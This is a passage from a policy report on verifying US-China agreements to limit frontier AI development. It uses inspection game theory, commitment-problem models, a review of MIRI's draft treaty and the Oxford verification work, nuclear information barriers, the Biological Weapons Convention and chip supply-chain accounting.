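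*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies this reasoning to a pause in frontier AI development by two rival powers. Each country gets 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 from a successful secret breakout, and 1.0 from the open race that follows if the other side catches the breakout in time. G is therefore 0.7 and L is 1.5, which gives a threshold of 32 per cent. The monitoring needed to reach that threshold is inversely proportional to the time available to respond. With a twelve-month window, the monitor needs to detect an ongoing violation at an average rate of once every 31 months. A rival with as much compute as the leader, but models six months behind, would catch up with a paused leader in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

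Governments might refuse to pay for monitoring good enough to deter cheating. In Gan's example, neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from the pause, and at the assumed cost this rules out an agreement once the window is shorter than 6.89 months. A good enough monitor could still deter cheating below that threshold, but both countries would rather race than pay for it. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost for illustration, so the 6.89 months is not a forecast. The finding that shorter windows require better monitoring is more reliable, and it matters because breakout times may shrink as chips accumulate during a pause.

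At a detection threshold of 32 per cent, 68 per cent of secret breakouts would succeed if anyone attempted them. That is tolerable only if the designer has judged the other side's incentives correctly. A government that wanted to hold a breakout's chance of success to 5 per cent, whatever its rival's incentives, would need nearly eight times as much monitoring in the same example.

### When each side anticipates the other

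So far the monitor has run at a fixed rate. But a verifier with limited resources has to choose when and where to look, and the operator tries to guess those choices. Avenhaus explains this inspection game with ticket checks on Munich's public transport. If inspectors checked everyone, every passenger would pay and the checks would waste money, but without any checks nobody would pay. Neither policy is stable, so both sides end up randomising.

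The inspectors check just often enough to make passengers indifferent between paying and dodging, so the chance of a check equals the fare divided by the fine. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, they check one passenger in twenty. Passengers dodge just often enough to make a check worth its cost, so if a check costs €1, one in sixty travels without a ticket. Oddly, the amount of dodging depends on the cost of a check and the fine, not on the fare.

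Munich's rate of checks was close to the one the formula gives, but the inspectors recovered only about half of what they cost. Random checks only work if the other side can't see them coming, and Avenhaus thinks one reason for the shortfall is that habitual dodgers often recognised the inspectors before the inspectors reached them.

Suppose that deterring a state from violating an arms control agreement takes a 40 per cent chance of detection, and that an inspection catches an ongoing violation 80 per cent of the time. The verifier then needs to inspect half the time. If better equipment raises the success rate to 100 per cent, inspecting 40 per cent of the time is enough. *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection* (Wittman, 1989) calls this a paradox of information, because the verifier uses the technology less often as it improves. Fewer inspections may therefore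 be a sign that a regime is working.

An AI classifier can run all the time at little extra cost, so the verifier has no reason to randomise over whether to switch it on. The scarce resource becomes the people who investigate alarms and visit sites, and the verifier's strategic choice is where to send them. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats inspection as a statistical test extended to cases where the inspected party can influence the data. This applies to classifiers because the operator chooses what the sensor records. A detection rate measured on cooperative operators may therefore be far too high for one who is trying to make a violation look normal.

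A smaller penalty can deter cheating if the operator can't tell when inspections happen. Avenhaus considers a violation whose gain grows steadily until someone detects it, with a thorough inspection at the end of the year and one extra visit before then. If the extra visit is flawless and the operator can see when it happens, the verifier's best choice is the middle of the year. The operator can then count on six months of gain, so the penalty has to exceed 50 per cent of a full year's gain. If the operator can't observe the visit and the verifier picks the date at random, a penalty of 37 per cent is enough. Remote software checks could have this advantage over human inspectors, who need visas and are usually seen arriving.

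### What false alarms do to the threshold

False alarms weaken deterrence by making compliance less attractive. If a complying operator faces a false alarm with probability α, and each one costs it F, compliance is worth −αF instead of zero. Cheating is then the worse choice only if

p > (G + αF) / (G + L).

Suppose the monitor that catches 10 per cent of violations a month also raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the months when the operator is complying. Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46 per cent. If an alarm leads to an investigation in which the innocent operator loses 5, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 40 to 49 per cent. The monitor still exceeds this, with a 72 per cent chance of detecting a twelve-month breakout. If the other side instead treats the first alarm as proof and imposes the full penalty of 15, the threshold rises to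 68 per cent, which the monitor barely exceeds. A quick and easy way for innocent operators to clear their names can therefore help deter cheating as much as a better sensor.

The verifier's incentives also affect how much cheating occurs. If the operator always complies, checking produces only false alarms, so the verifier is tempted to stop, which gives the operator a reason to cheat. Avenhaus shows that some cheating therefore persists in equilibrium. Suppose missing a violation rather than catching it hurts the verifier ten times as much as a false alarm does. With a 60 per cent detection rate and a 10 per cent false alarm rate, the operator cheats about 1.6 per cent of the time. A 30 per cent false alarm rate raises that to about 4.8 per cent.

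The verifier can avoid this by committing in advance. If it announces that it will always check and how sensitive the checks will be, the operator's best response can be to comply every time. The best setting is the lowest false alarm rate that still deters cheating. The operator has to believe the announcement, and automated monitoring may help because a treaty can fix a classifier's settings and keep it running after officials have lost interest, though they could still ignore its alarms.

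O'Neill points out in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* that good monitoring can also make individual alarms harder to interpret. Suppose a poor system catches 50 per cent of violations, flags 10 per cent of compliant operators, and deters so little that 20 per cent of operators cheat. Then 56 per cent of its alarms are real. A better system catches 90 per cent of violations and flags 5 per cent of compliant operators, so only 1 per cent of operators cheat, and only 15 per cent of its alarms are real. On this argument, the system that gives more ambiguous evidence can be the better one, although American officials during the Cold War wanted systems that gave unambiguous evidence.

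### Why a perfect monitor may not be enough

A perfect monitor has p = 1, which exceeds G/(G + L) as long as L is greater than zero. But L is not greater than zero if a state would still come out ahead after everyone knew what it was doing. No detection rate would deter such a state, and it could openly leave the agreement instead of cheating in secret.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, shows how a bargain can fail this way even when both governments fully know each other's strength and motives. Suppose state A will be much stronger than state B next year. A would gladly promise not to exploit its new strength, since a war now would hurt both sides. But B knows that A will have good reason to demand more once it is stronger, so B may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Fearon stresses that the peacetime terms B would have to accept later can be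 enough to make it fight now, even if it doesn't fear an attack.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds the same mechanism behind several kinds of war. He shows that bargaining breaks down when power shifts in a single period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains to be shared after each side has received as much as it could secure by force. In the simplest case, let d be the fraction of the stakes that a war would destroy and Δ the coming increase in A's chance of winning. If both states care enough about the future, B fights when Δ(1 − d) > d. For example, if war would destroy 20 per cent of the stakes, B would fight to prevent a shift of more than 25 percentage points.

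The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. Powell discusses a model in which two states bargain over territory that makes its owner stronger. They never fight if each small concession changes the military balance only slightly, but they may fight if one piece of territory, such as a mountain pass, changes the balance all at once. An AI capability that suddenly gave its owner a large military advantage would be like the pass.

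Both parties to an AI agreement could face this problem, because the one about to pull ahead would have a reason to leave and the one about to fall behind would have a reason to act first. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that commitment problems of this kind create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state develops superintelligence. Better monitoring would not remove the weaker state's reason to act first, and could strengthen it, since that state would see how little time it had left.

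Fearon doubts that fear of a rival's growth often causes a war by itself. German leaders in 1914 worried about rising Russian power, but they also seem to have hoped that Russia would back down, so the worry mostly made them more willing to risk war. Fearon also says that a rising state can have an incentive to limit the sources of its new strength to avoid being attacked. A cap on AI training could be such a limit, and monitoring would let the rival verify it. The rival would be less reassured if the capped state could quickly rebuild its advantage after leaving the agreement.

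### When repeated dealings help

The usual reply to Fearon and Powell is that governments deal with each other year after year. A state that cheats today can lose the benefits of cooperation in every later year, and this loss can make L large without any guarantor. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model an arms control deal on these lines. In each period, a cheater can spend k on a forbidden programme, which succeeds with probability λ. If it doesn't succeed, the other side detects the attempt with probability τ. The deal can hold if

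δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλW − k,

where δ is the weight a state gives to the next period compared with this one, W is what success would be worth to the cheater compared with being punished, and S is the surplus the deal creates for the two sides together. The right side is the temptation to cheat. The left side is the most the cheater could forfeit, weighted by the chance that its cheating comes to light.

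Suppose, for illustration, that δ = 0.95, k = 1, W = 50 and λ = 0.1, so that a breakout takes ten periods on average. With no detection before the programme succeeds, the deal has to create a surplus of at least 39. A 20 per cent chance of detection per period lowers that minimum to 14, and a 50 per cent chance lowers it to about 7. Two governments with only a modest interest in cooperating could then keep a deal that would otherwise have required a very strong interest. Coe and Vaynman write that when a deal of this kind is viable, it lets the two sides escape the commitment problem.

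If the breakout succeeds 60 per cent of the time within a single period, the surplus has to be at least 29 even with perfect monitoring, compared with 4 for the slower breakout. Coe and Vaynman assume short periods and a small λ, so that the other side always has time to react. This example deliberately breaks that assumption, and it is the case where repetition helps least.

Fearon gives a starker version, in which two gunslingers would each most like to shoot the other in the back but both prefer peace to a gunfight. Even if they will meet every day for the rest of their lives, the threat of retaliation doesn't deter them, because whoever is shot first can't retaliate. Much of the disagreement about AI agreements is over whether a breakout would likewise leave the other side unable to respond. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* observes that some nuclear agreements rested partly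 on parity and mutual vulnerability, and that an AI race that might end in a durable monopoly may offer no comparable basis for restraint.

Gan's simulation suggests that how much detection deters cheating depends heavily on how far apart the rivals start. In one run, the follower cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause and the leader does nothing until the pause ends. The follower overtakes the leader's frozen models, but the leader still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6, because the follower's own research runs at only about 13 per cent of the leader's speed. Cheating gives the follower a temporary lead, which is very valuable only if the follower can use it before the leader catches up. Between equals, a cheater is ahead at once, and if any lead is decisive, no finite amount of monitoring will deter cheating.

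Monitoring can therefore turn a one-shot temptation into a repeated game if it catches a violation while the victim can still recover. The victim also has to want to respond. In Gan's main example, a country that restarts its own programme after an alarm gets a payoff of 1.0, compared with 0.6 if it keeps waiting, so its threat to restart is believable. If racing were dangerous enough, waiting would be better even after a confirmed violation, and a rival who knew this could cheat openly. Even when all these conditions hold, good monitoring does not guarantee cooperation. A race remains an equilibrium in Gan's model, because a country that expects the other to race does best by racing too.

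*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests comparing possible agreements by how much each would raise the first defector's chance of winning the race. If verification were close to real time, a defector would have very little time, perhaps only hours, to complete its decisive move. Few violations are likely to be that fast. But if governments came to believe that such a fast violation was possible, an agreement that relied on verification alone would become unstable and dangerous.

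The arithmetic so far implies that the parties should monitor as much as they can afford, but Coe and Vaynman think money is rarely the limit. Inspections that raise τ can also reveal a country's weaknesses, which a rival can exploit in a war or an arms race. A state may therefore refuse the access that would make its promise believable, even if it intends to comply.

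## Choosing a rule that can be checked without exposing secrets

How much access inspectors need depends mostly on what the agreement prohibits. They would have to examine almost everything a laboratory does to enforce a ban on "dangerous AI", but they would only have to count chips to enforce a limit on the number in a building. The narrower rule exposes fewer secrets but leaves more of the danger unregulated.

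### Turning a goal into something an inspector can check

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, fear that superintelligence built with today's methods would cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), four of them drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building it. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test whether an AI could do this, and nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before its developer trains it.

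The draft therefore limits compute and chips, which people can count. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes this step as turning goals into "concrete, checkable claims". A group of Chinese and Western researchers wrote the paper, and the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, published it on 24 November.

Each substitution is imperfect. A clever method could produce a dangerous model with little compute, and a large model for medical research might be harmless. MIRI's draft restricts research to address the first problem and allows exemptions to address the second.

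The definitions also have to be tight enough that an operator can't escape the rule by relabelling its work. A chip can perform roughly twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so two honest engineers could report different totals for the same job. The draft requires operators to count the actual operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. It also defines training as any process that optimises a model's parameters, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

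Finally, the claim should be one that an honest operator can prove. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues point out that it is much easier to show that something exists than that it doesn't. Proving that China has no forbidden training run would mean ruling one out across the whole country, whereas inspectors can check that 20,000 listed chips ran only the declared jobs last month by working through the list. They still need another way to find out whether the list is complete.

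### What MIRI's draft would limit

The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs need no permission. Further training of an existing model has a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP. Any connected group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 in total in 2025) must be registered and kept in a declared, monitored facility.

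These limits are strict. MIRI would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold above which developers merely have extra duties. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 by mid-2025. MIRI chose a low number because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take, and because improving methods let developers do more with the same compute each year. It describes all its numbers as guesses.

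The hardware limit would make a banned training run very slow on an unregistered cluster, but would not prevent a run that should have had approval. Sixteen H100s running at half their maximum 8-bit speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At that rate, they would reach the approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about a week, but would need two years to reach the ban threshold of 10^24.

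Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit the register, which it would then update at least every 90 days. It would also give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A technical body would coordinate the checks under an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China.

Two of the draft's provisions look hard to reconcile with the rivalry it is meant to manage. A country that suspects a hidden site can request a challenge inspection, but the council has to approve the request by consensus. As written, this would let Washington or Beijing block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention does not give the accused state that power.

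The other difficulty is secrecy. Before a training run above 10^22 FLOP, the developer has to report all its training code and data to the technical body, and inspectors check that the code uses only approved methods. The inspectors may not remove data or storage devices, and the site has to log their access. But the technical body must pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to both governments, so American companies would in effect be showing their code to Chinese officials, and Chinese companies would be showing theirs to American officials. The damage might be smaller than it sounds, because the approved methods would be on a shared list and the most valuable training would have stopped. It is still a lot to ask of two governments that review each other's AI products for security threats.

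### Five possible rules

The draft combines several rules that negotiators could also adopt separately:

| Rule | Who would observe what | What it misses | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | Inspectors review code, logs and chip use at declared sites | Gains from better methods, or from heavier use of a finished model | Training code and data |
| Register of chips | Inspectors match chips to declared locations and sales records | What the chips are doing, and chips nobody declared | Location and size of every site |
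| Inference only on certain chips | Inspectors check the cables that connect the chips | Harmful uses of a finished model | Very few |
| Only approved models in use | Verification hardware compares each model's digital fingerprint with a list | What users do with the model, and copies on other machines | Which models run where |
| Ban on some research | Interviewers, auditors and intelligence agencies keep track of researchers | Small teams with ordinary computers | Researchers' ideas and private lives |

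A cap on training compute comes closest to the original goal. Negotiators could start with a weaker rule, such as the possible US-China agreement described in War on the Rocks, which would let a state exceed a compute threshold if it declared the run in advance and let the other side monitor it. This would reduce surprise without stopping development. It would suit two governments that both expect AI to keep advancing and don't think a short lead would become a lasting monopoly. A government that expected such a monopoly would have little reason to declare a run that might secure it.

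A register is easier to check than a cap because inspectors can count chips without knowing what the chips are used for. A register alone doesn't restrain anyone, but most of the other rules depend on it because inspectors have to know which machines to examine. Scher and colleagues expect their 16-chip limit to be difficult to enforce, and chose it partly because a lower limit would be even harder to enforce.

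The inference-only rule relies on the fact that, with the methods of 2025, chips training a large model together have to exchange far more data than chips running a finished one. If inspectors make sure that only slow cables connect the chips, the operator can serve a chatbot but will struggle to train its successor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explored arrangements of this kind, and Harack and colleagues say such arrangements could make a violation roughly a hundred times as expensive. The inspectors would not need to see any code, data or user conversations.

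Protecting this privacy makes the rule blunt. Slow cables also hamper permitted work that needs fast connections, and they make forbidden training expensive but not impossible. Harack and colleagues think only finer controls, which need more information, could amount to a true ban. The rule would also weaken if engineers learned to train well over slow connections, so MIRI's draft restricts research on that too.

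A rule that only approved models may run could cover what an inference-only rule leaves out. The operator would declare which model it intends to run on which machines, and verification hardware would confirm the match using a digital fingerprint, without revealing the model. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the model's files, and even a small change to the model produces a different one. But somebody has to decide beforehand that the model is safe, and that decision has to hold for everything users might do with it. An approved model could still help someone find a software flaw for an attack. Verifying how people use the model would mean examining their queries, which contain the most sensitive information.

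MIRI's paper described this gap as tolerable because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence research by themselves. Few people would say the same of the models of late 2026. The paper had warned that monitoring inference would become harder, perhaps impossible, if more capable models arrived before an agreement.

A research ban is the hardest of the five to verify. The draft would restrict work on better general training methods, training across scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips, while permitting most applied research. It estimates that about 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies and that only hundreds are critical to frontier development. Governments could interview many of them, track where they work, and place auditors in organisations that used to do the banned work. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences,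 and the draft acknowledges that a new approach to machine intelligence might need only a few researchers and commonly available computers.

The draft does include one indirect check on forbidden research. Medium-sized training runs may use only listed methods, so an unfamiliar technique in the code would be evidence that somebody had done such research. This would catch a group that used its discovery in a declared facility, but not one that kept it for later.

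### What the Oxford researchers think states could verify

Harack and colleagues deliberately chose assumptions that make verification difficult. They assumed that developers could spread training over many small data centres without losing much efficiency, that methods would improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that an agreement might have to cover that work. They then asked which agreements states could verify now and which they could verify after five years of serious effort.

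Members of a joint project can already verify agreements to pool resources fairly well, because they can see how the project spends what they contribute. States can also share chips or knowledge verifiably, if the sender can tolerate the risk that the receiver will misuse them. Rules about what data centres compute are not verifiable today, but the authors think they would be after the five years. They rate a system to detect and respond to AI emergencies as "maybe" verifiable on the same timescale. Detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would still be hard to verify by then.

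The main obstacle to monitoring data centres is that a rival can see the buildings but not the calculations inside them. Spies may learn something, but not enough to track every job reliably. The operator therefore has to provide evidence of what it runs, and most data centres lack equipment that would let a rival trust that evidence.

The proposed solution uses cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string of characters that fixes the contents of a file without revealing them. The operator's equipment would produce one for each piece of code, data or model it used. Later, the operator would hand over the files inside a neutral data centre that both sides had jointly built and guarded. Software there would confirm that the files matched the commitments, test them against the rules, and release only the result.

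Some leading chips already have security features that could produce such commitments. Adding new features to chips would take years and might need help from companies such as Nvidia and Huawei. Separate devices attached to network equipment might take only months to develop, but their cost and performance at scale are uncertain.

Rules about inference are harder to check than rules about training because the records contain private or military information, even a small amount of use can be dangerous, and the most thorough checks take far longer than the inference itself. One proposal is to check a random sample once the operator has committed to the full record, perhaps after a delay so that the information is less sensitive.

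Weapons raise these problems and one more. To confirm that a drone's software can't fire by itself, an inspector would have to study parts of the drone that the agreement doesn't cover. The owner could install different software after the inspector left.

MIRI was more optimistic, and thought its draft would have been technically sufficient in 2025. The two groups disagree more about what states would tolerate than about technology. MIRI would keep foreign inspectors in data centres and switch off any chips they couldn't verify. Harack and colleagues wanted a system that an army could accept for its own secret work.

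Shih and colleagues divide verification methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. The methods in MIRI's draft fit these headings fairly well. Interviews, auditors and whistleblowers are forms of oversight. Rerunning a declared job to see whether the result matches is a kind of proof. Slow cables and tamper-resistant chips are infrastructure. Shih and colleagues regard the three as complementary, which makes sense because an operator can deceive an auditor, omit a job from the records it submits for proof, or tamper with a device, but would find it harder to do all three consistently.

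All of these differ from self-reporting, which many national rules now ask of companies. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that such reports can't replace outside verification.

### What inspections give away

Inspections can expose a country's weaknesses, which creates what Coe and Vaynman call a trade-off between transparency and security. They think this trade-off is the main reason arms control is so rare. In the version of their study published in 2020, they found evidence of it in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, in the great powers' rivalry between the world wars, and in the Cold War. By their estimate, these arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries.

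The fear that inspections will expose secrets can be reasonable, as it was in Iraq. UN inspectors looking for banned weapons wanted access to the security services that helped hide the weapons. Saddam Hussein obstructed the inspectors partly because the same services protected him from a coup. In December 1998, American and British aircraft bombed some of those services' buildings. The next month, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspectors' work to eavesdrop on Iraqi security communications.

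Coe and Vaynman's model can show how exposing secrets might prevent a deal. In the earlier numerical example, an agreement needed a surplus of at least 7 to be viable when the chance of detecting a violation was 50 per cent per period, and at least 14 when it was 20 per cent. Suppose an agreement would create a surplus of 10 before counting any harm from exposed secrets. Light inspections with a 20 per cent chance of detection aren't enough. Heavier inspections with a 50 per cent chance are enough only if the secrets they expose reduce the surplus by no more than 3. If they reduce it by 4, the remaining surplus is 6 and the deal fails at both levels of access, even though both governments would have liked it.

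An AI inspection could expose secrets such as training code or the parameters of a model that cost billions of dollars to develop. It could also help an enemy choose targets. MIRI openly says that putting chips in a few declared places makes it easier to disable them if a country breaks the agreement. An army that relied on those chips would see a register of their locations as a list of targets for its enemies. Harack and colleagues suggest keeping AI facilities away from sensitive military sites. They also suggest studying whether monitors could travel with data centres built in shipping containers, so that the verifier could check the chips without knowing where they were.

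Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, argues that technologies such as AI and small satellites can make agreements harder to reach if they improve espionage along with monitoring. The effect depends on how much a technology lets one state observe another without permission, whether the monitored state can control what it reveals, and whether the technology also helps cheaters hide.

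AI could make a rule easier or harder to check, and it could protect secrets or expose them. Software that searches satellite images for new data centres reduces the need for inspectors on the ground, but an operator could also use AI to produce convincing false records. A model with access to a company's logs could infer things that a human inspector wouldn't have time to notice, and the company might be unable to confirm that it hadn't. A more capable monitor is therefore more acceptable only if its owner can prove that it collects no more than the parties agreed.

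Some technologies are also much easier to inspect than others. Political scientists compared two dozen weapons technologies and found that the prospects for arms control depended on whether military and civilian uses look different, and on how widely armies and the economy use the technology. Warships were easy to tell from cargo ships, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspectors. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also make bomb material, but nuclear facilities are fairly isolated, so inspectors who visit one learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. This helps explain why so many states let them in.

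The hardest technology to regulate is one that is widespread and looks the same in civilian and military use. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons, but failed, partly because adequate inspections would have exposed too much about their other space systems. The same researchers expect AI to fall into this category, and suggest that states regulate how they use AI rather than which systems they possess. Under such a rule, however, a state could respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

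Their forecast may be too gloomy for rules about hardware, because states can sometimes make military and civilian uses of a technology easier to tell apart. In 1964 a proposed freeze on ballistic missiles failed, in large part because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space rockets, and rejected the inspections that would have distinguished them. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets were not, and the United States stopped asking for inspections. MIRI's proposal to keep AI chips in separate buildings from other computers could have a similar effect. It would help a verifier identify the buildings that hold AI chips, but not determine whether a hospital or an army is using them.

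### Can a narrow answer replace broad access?

Many technical researchers reply that a verifier needs only the answer to an agreed question and doesn't have to see the secrets. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, calls this structured transparency. The parties choose a few claims that outsiders can check, and withhold model weights, training data and customer data. The idea also has support in China. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, argues that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data.

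Nuclear scientists have worked on the same problem for decades. An inspector who wants to confirm that an object is a warhead can measure the radiation it emits, but a detailed measurement also reveals the warhead's design. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurement, compares it with agreed criteria and shows only a green or red light. In the late 1990s, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed criteria such as the presence of plutonium, its suitability for weapons and a minimum mass. American scientists demonstrated such a system to Russian officials at Los Alamos in 2000.

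Both sides have to trust the box. The owner of the warhead worries that it secretly stores the measurement, while the inspector worries that the owner has rigged it to show green. One remedy is to make several identical boxes. The inspector chooses one at random for the measurement and takes others home to dismantle. If the owner has rigged one box in ten, there is a 10 per cent chance that the inspector will use it for the measurement, and rigging more boxes makes discovery more likely. Simple electronics also help. In 2019 the physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built an information barrier around a processor from the 1970s, which is simple enough to examine and was made before anyone planned to use it this way.

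Physicists have also designed a test that never records the secret. The owner preloads a set of detectors with the reverse of the pattern that a genuine warhead would produce. Neutrons passing through a matching warhead then bring every detector to the same count, which reveals nothing about the design, whereas a fake leaves a visible pattern. The inspector chooses at random which set of detectors to use on a reference warhead and which on the object in question, so an owner who preloads them dishonestly risks being caught. Researchers at Princeton demonstrated the principle in 2016 with metal cubes in place of warheads.

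This work supports the technical part of the reply, since a verifier can get a useful answer without seeing the design. The political record is weaker, because no treaty has yet relied on an information barrier to verify warheads, despite more than 25 years of demonstrations. Governments have been more willing to accept cruder limits on access. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could weigh vehicles leaving a factory and x-ray some of them, but could not enter the factory.

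AI development is harder to check than warheads in some respects. An inspector can examine a warhead directly, but checking what was trained last month depends on the quality of the records. The equipment is also much harder to trust. Harack and colleagues say that nobody can verify the full structure of a finished leading-edge chip, and that the techniques that might do so would destroy it. They therefore favour simpler devices outside the chip, which the two sides could build together in older factories. An AI inspector sealed inside a neutral data centre could answer more complicated questions, but would be far harder to examine than a box with two lights.

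Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret if the verifier can ask enough questions. Suppose a verifier can choose any amount of compute and ask whether a training run exceeded it. If the run is known to have used between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, six well-chosen questions would narrow its size to a range about 7 per cent wide. The agreement therefore has to fix the questions in advance and limit how often the verifier can ask them. These limits make the system safer for the operator, but they also make it harder for the verifier to follow up on something unexpected.

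### The Biological Weapons Convention

Governments that can't agree on inspections sometimes ban a weapon anyway. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, prohibits states from developing or stockpiling biological weapons but has no formal inspection system. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, describe how the Soviet Union violated the treaty by running a secret weapons programme, which defectors later exposed.

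An earlier warning came in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but had no right to visit the laboratory. A state could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the biological weapons programme only in 1992, three years after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain.

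In 2001 the United States rejected a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention that states had spent years negotiating. The same equipment can make vaccines or weapons, so inspectors would have needed access to commercial laboratories and biodefence research. American officials said the proposed visits would put trade secrets at risk and still fail to catch a determined cheat. Both objections could apply to an AI agreement that let inspectors into data centres without giving them a reliable way to tell permitted from forbidden work.

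The great powers accepted an unverifiable ban on biological weapons partly because they thought the weapons had little military value, so a rival's cheating seemed unlikely to endanger them. They were more cautious about chemical weapons, and signed a convention only after decades of work on verification. Harack and colleagues expect states to treat a major AI agreement more like the chemical one, because a government that considers AI strategically decisive could not risk learning about a violation from a defector many years later.

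## Finding the chips and any undeclared data centres

A register of AI chips is only useful if it is complete. A government that declared 95 per cent of its chips and kept the rest in a secret data centre could pass every inspection of its declared sites. To rule this out, a verifier can account for every chip the factories have made and search for undeclared data centres. Scher and Thiergart would rely mainly on counting chips. Only a few factories make advanced chips, whereas a secret data centre could be almost anywhere, and developers are getting better at training one model across several sites.

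### How small a hidden cluster matters

If an agreement forbids smaller training runs, verifiers have to find smaller clusters. *How to Catch a GPU* compares proposals that would ban training runs starting at thresholds from 10^24 FLOP, in MIRI's draft treaty, to 10^27 FLOP. The table gives cluster sizes in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the cluster's computing power, assuming each H100 performs 10^15 operations a second.

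| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP | What shows from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 hours | 4 months | Rows of cooling units, generators, a substation |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 1.2 days | 3 years | Cooling towers or large chillers |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | 32 years | Chillers like those on a hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 4 months | 300 years | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container |

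A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about three years to exceed a limit of 10^27 FLOP, so the verifier could concentrate on larger sites. The same cluster would exceed a limit of 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day, so enforcing that limit would depend on finding small sites too, which are the hardest to detect.

Scher and colleagues would start monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day of the agreement, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest, down to 16, within two years. The later deadlines roughly match how long a cluster of each size would take to reach the banned amount of training compute. The first deadline is realistic only if governments locate the largest clusters before the agreement takes effect, as the draft expects.

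### Counting chips from the factory onwards

A count of AI chips would start with their supply chain, which is very narrow. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory at scale outside China. A verifier with access to records from each stage could check that the numbers of processors, memory stacks and finished chips are consistent, so a factory that understated its output would need its suppliers to lie as well.

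Sales records from chip makers and server builders show who bought the chips, and the verifier compares these records with what the buyers declare. Most of the register would fill quickly, because Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to the research group Epoch AI.

China's own chips need a separate count. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 of its Ascend chips in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025. Analysts can check such figures against the supply of memory chips, since Epoch AI finds that a memory shortage is the main limit on Huawei's output. The United States would still need access to Chinese factory records to get an actual count, and China would need similar access to the records of Nvidia and TSMC.

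The verifier also has to confirm that the declared chips are at their registered sites, because an operator could list chips at an open site and run them at a secret one. Inspectors can do this by checking a random sample of serial numbers. If 1 per cent of the chips at a site are missing, a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 0.1 per cent are missing, inspectors need to check about 3,000 for the same chance.

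A country could also hide extra chips at a declared site, where their heat and power use attract no attention. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes that these chips might sit among the declared ones, in areas that supposedly contain none, or in secret rooms, or might be moved around during an inspection. It proposes comparing the building with its plans and searching for undeclared items as well as counting declared ones.

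### A stock balance and its errors

Subtracting the declared and retired chips from total production leaves the number that nobody has accounted for. This example uses invented figures, in millions of H100-equivalents, for a world stock of about the size that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* dataset has tracked:

| | Estimate | Error with rough records | Error with good records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 20.0 | ± 1.0 | ± 0.10 |
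| Declared | 18.8 | ± 0.2 | ± 0.05 |
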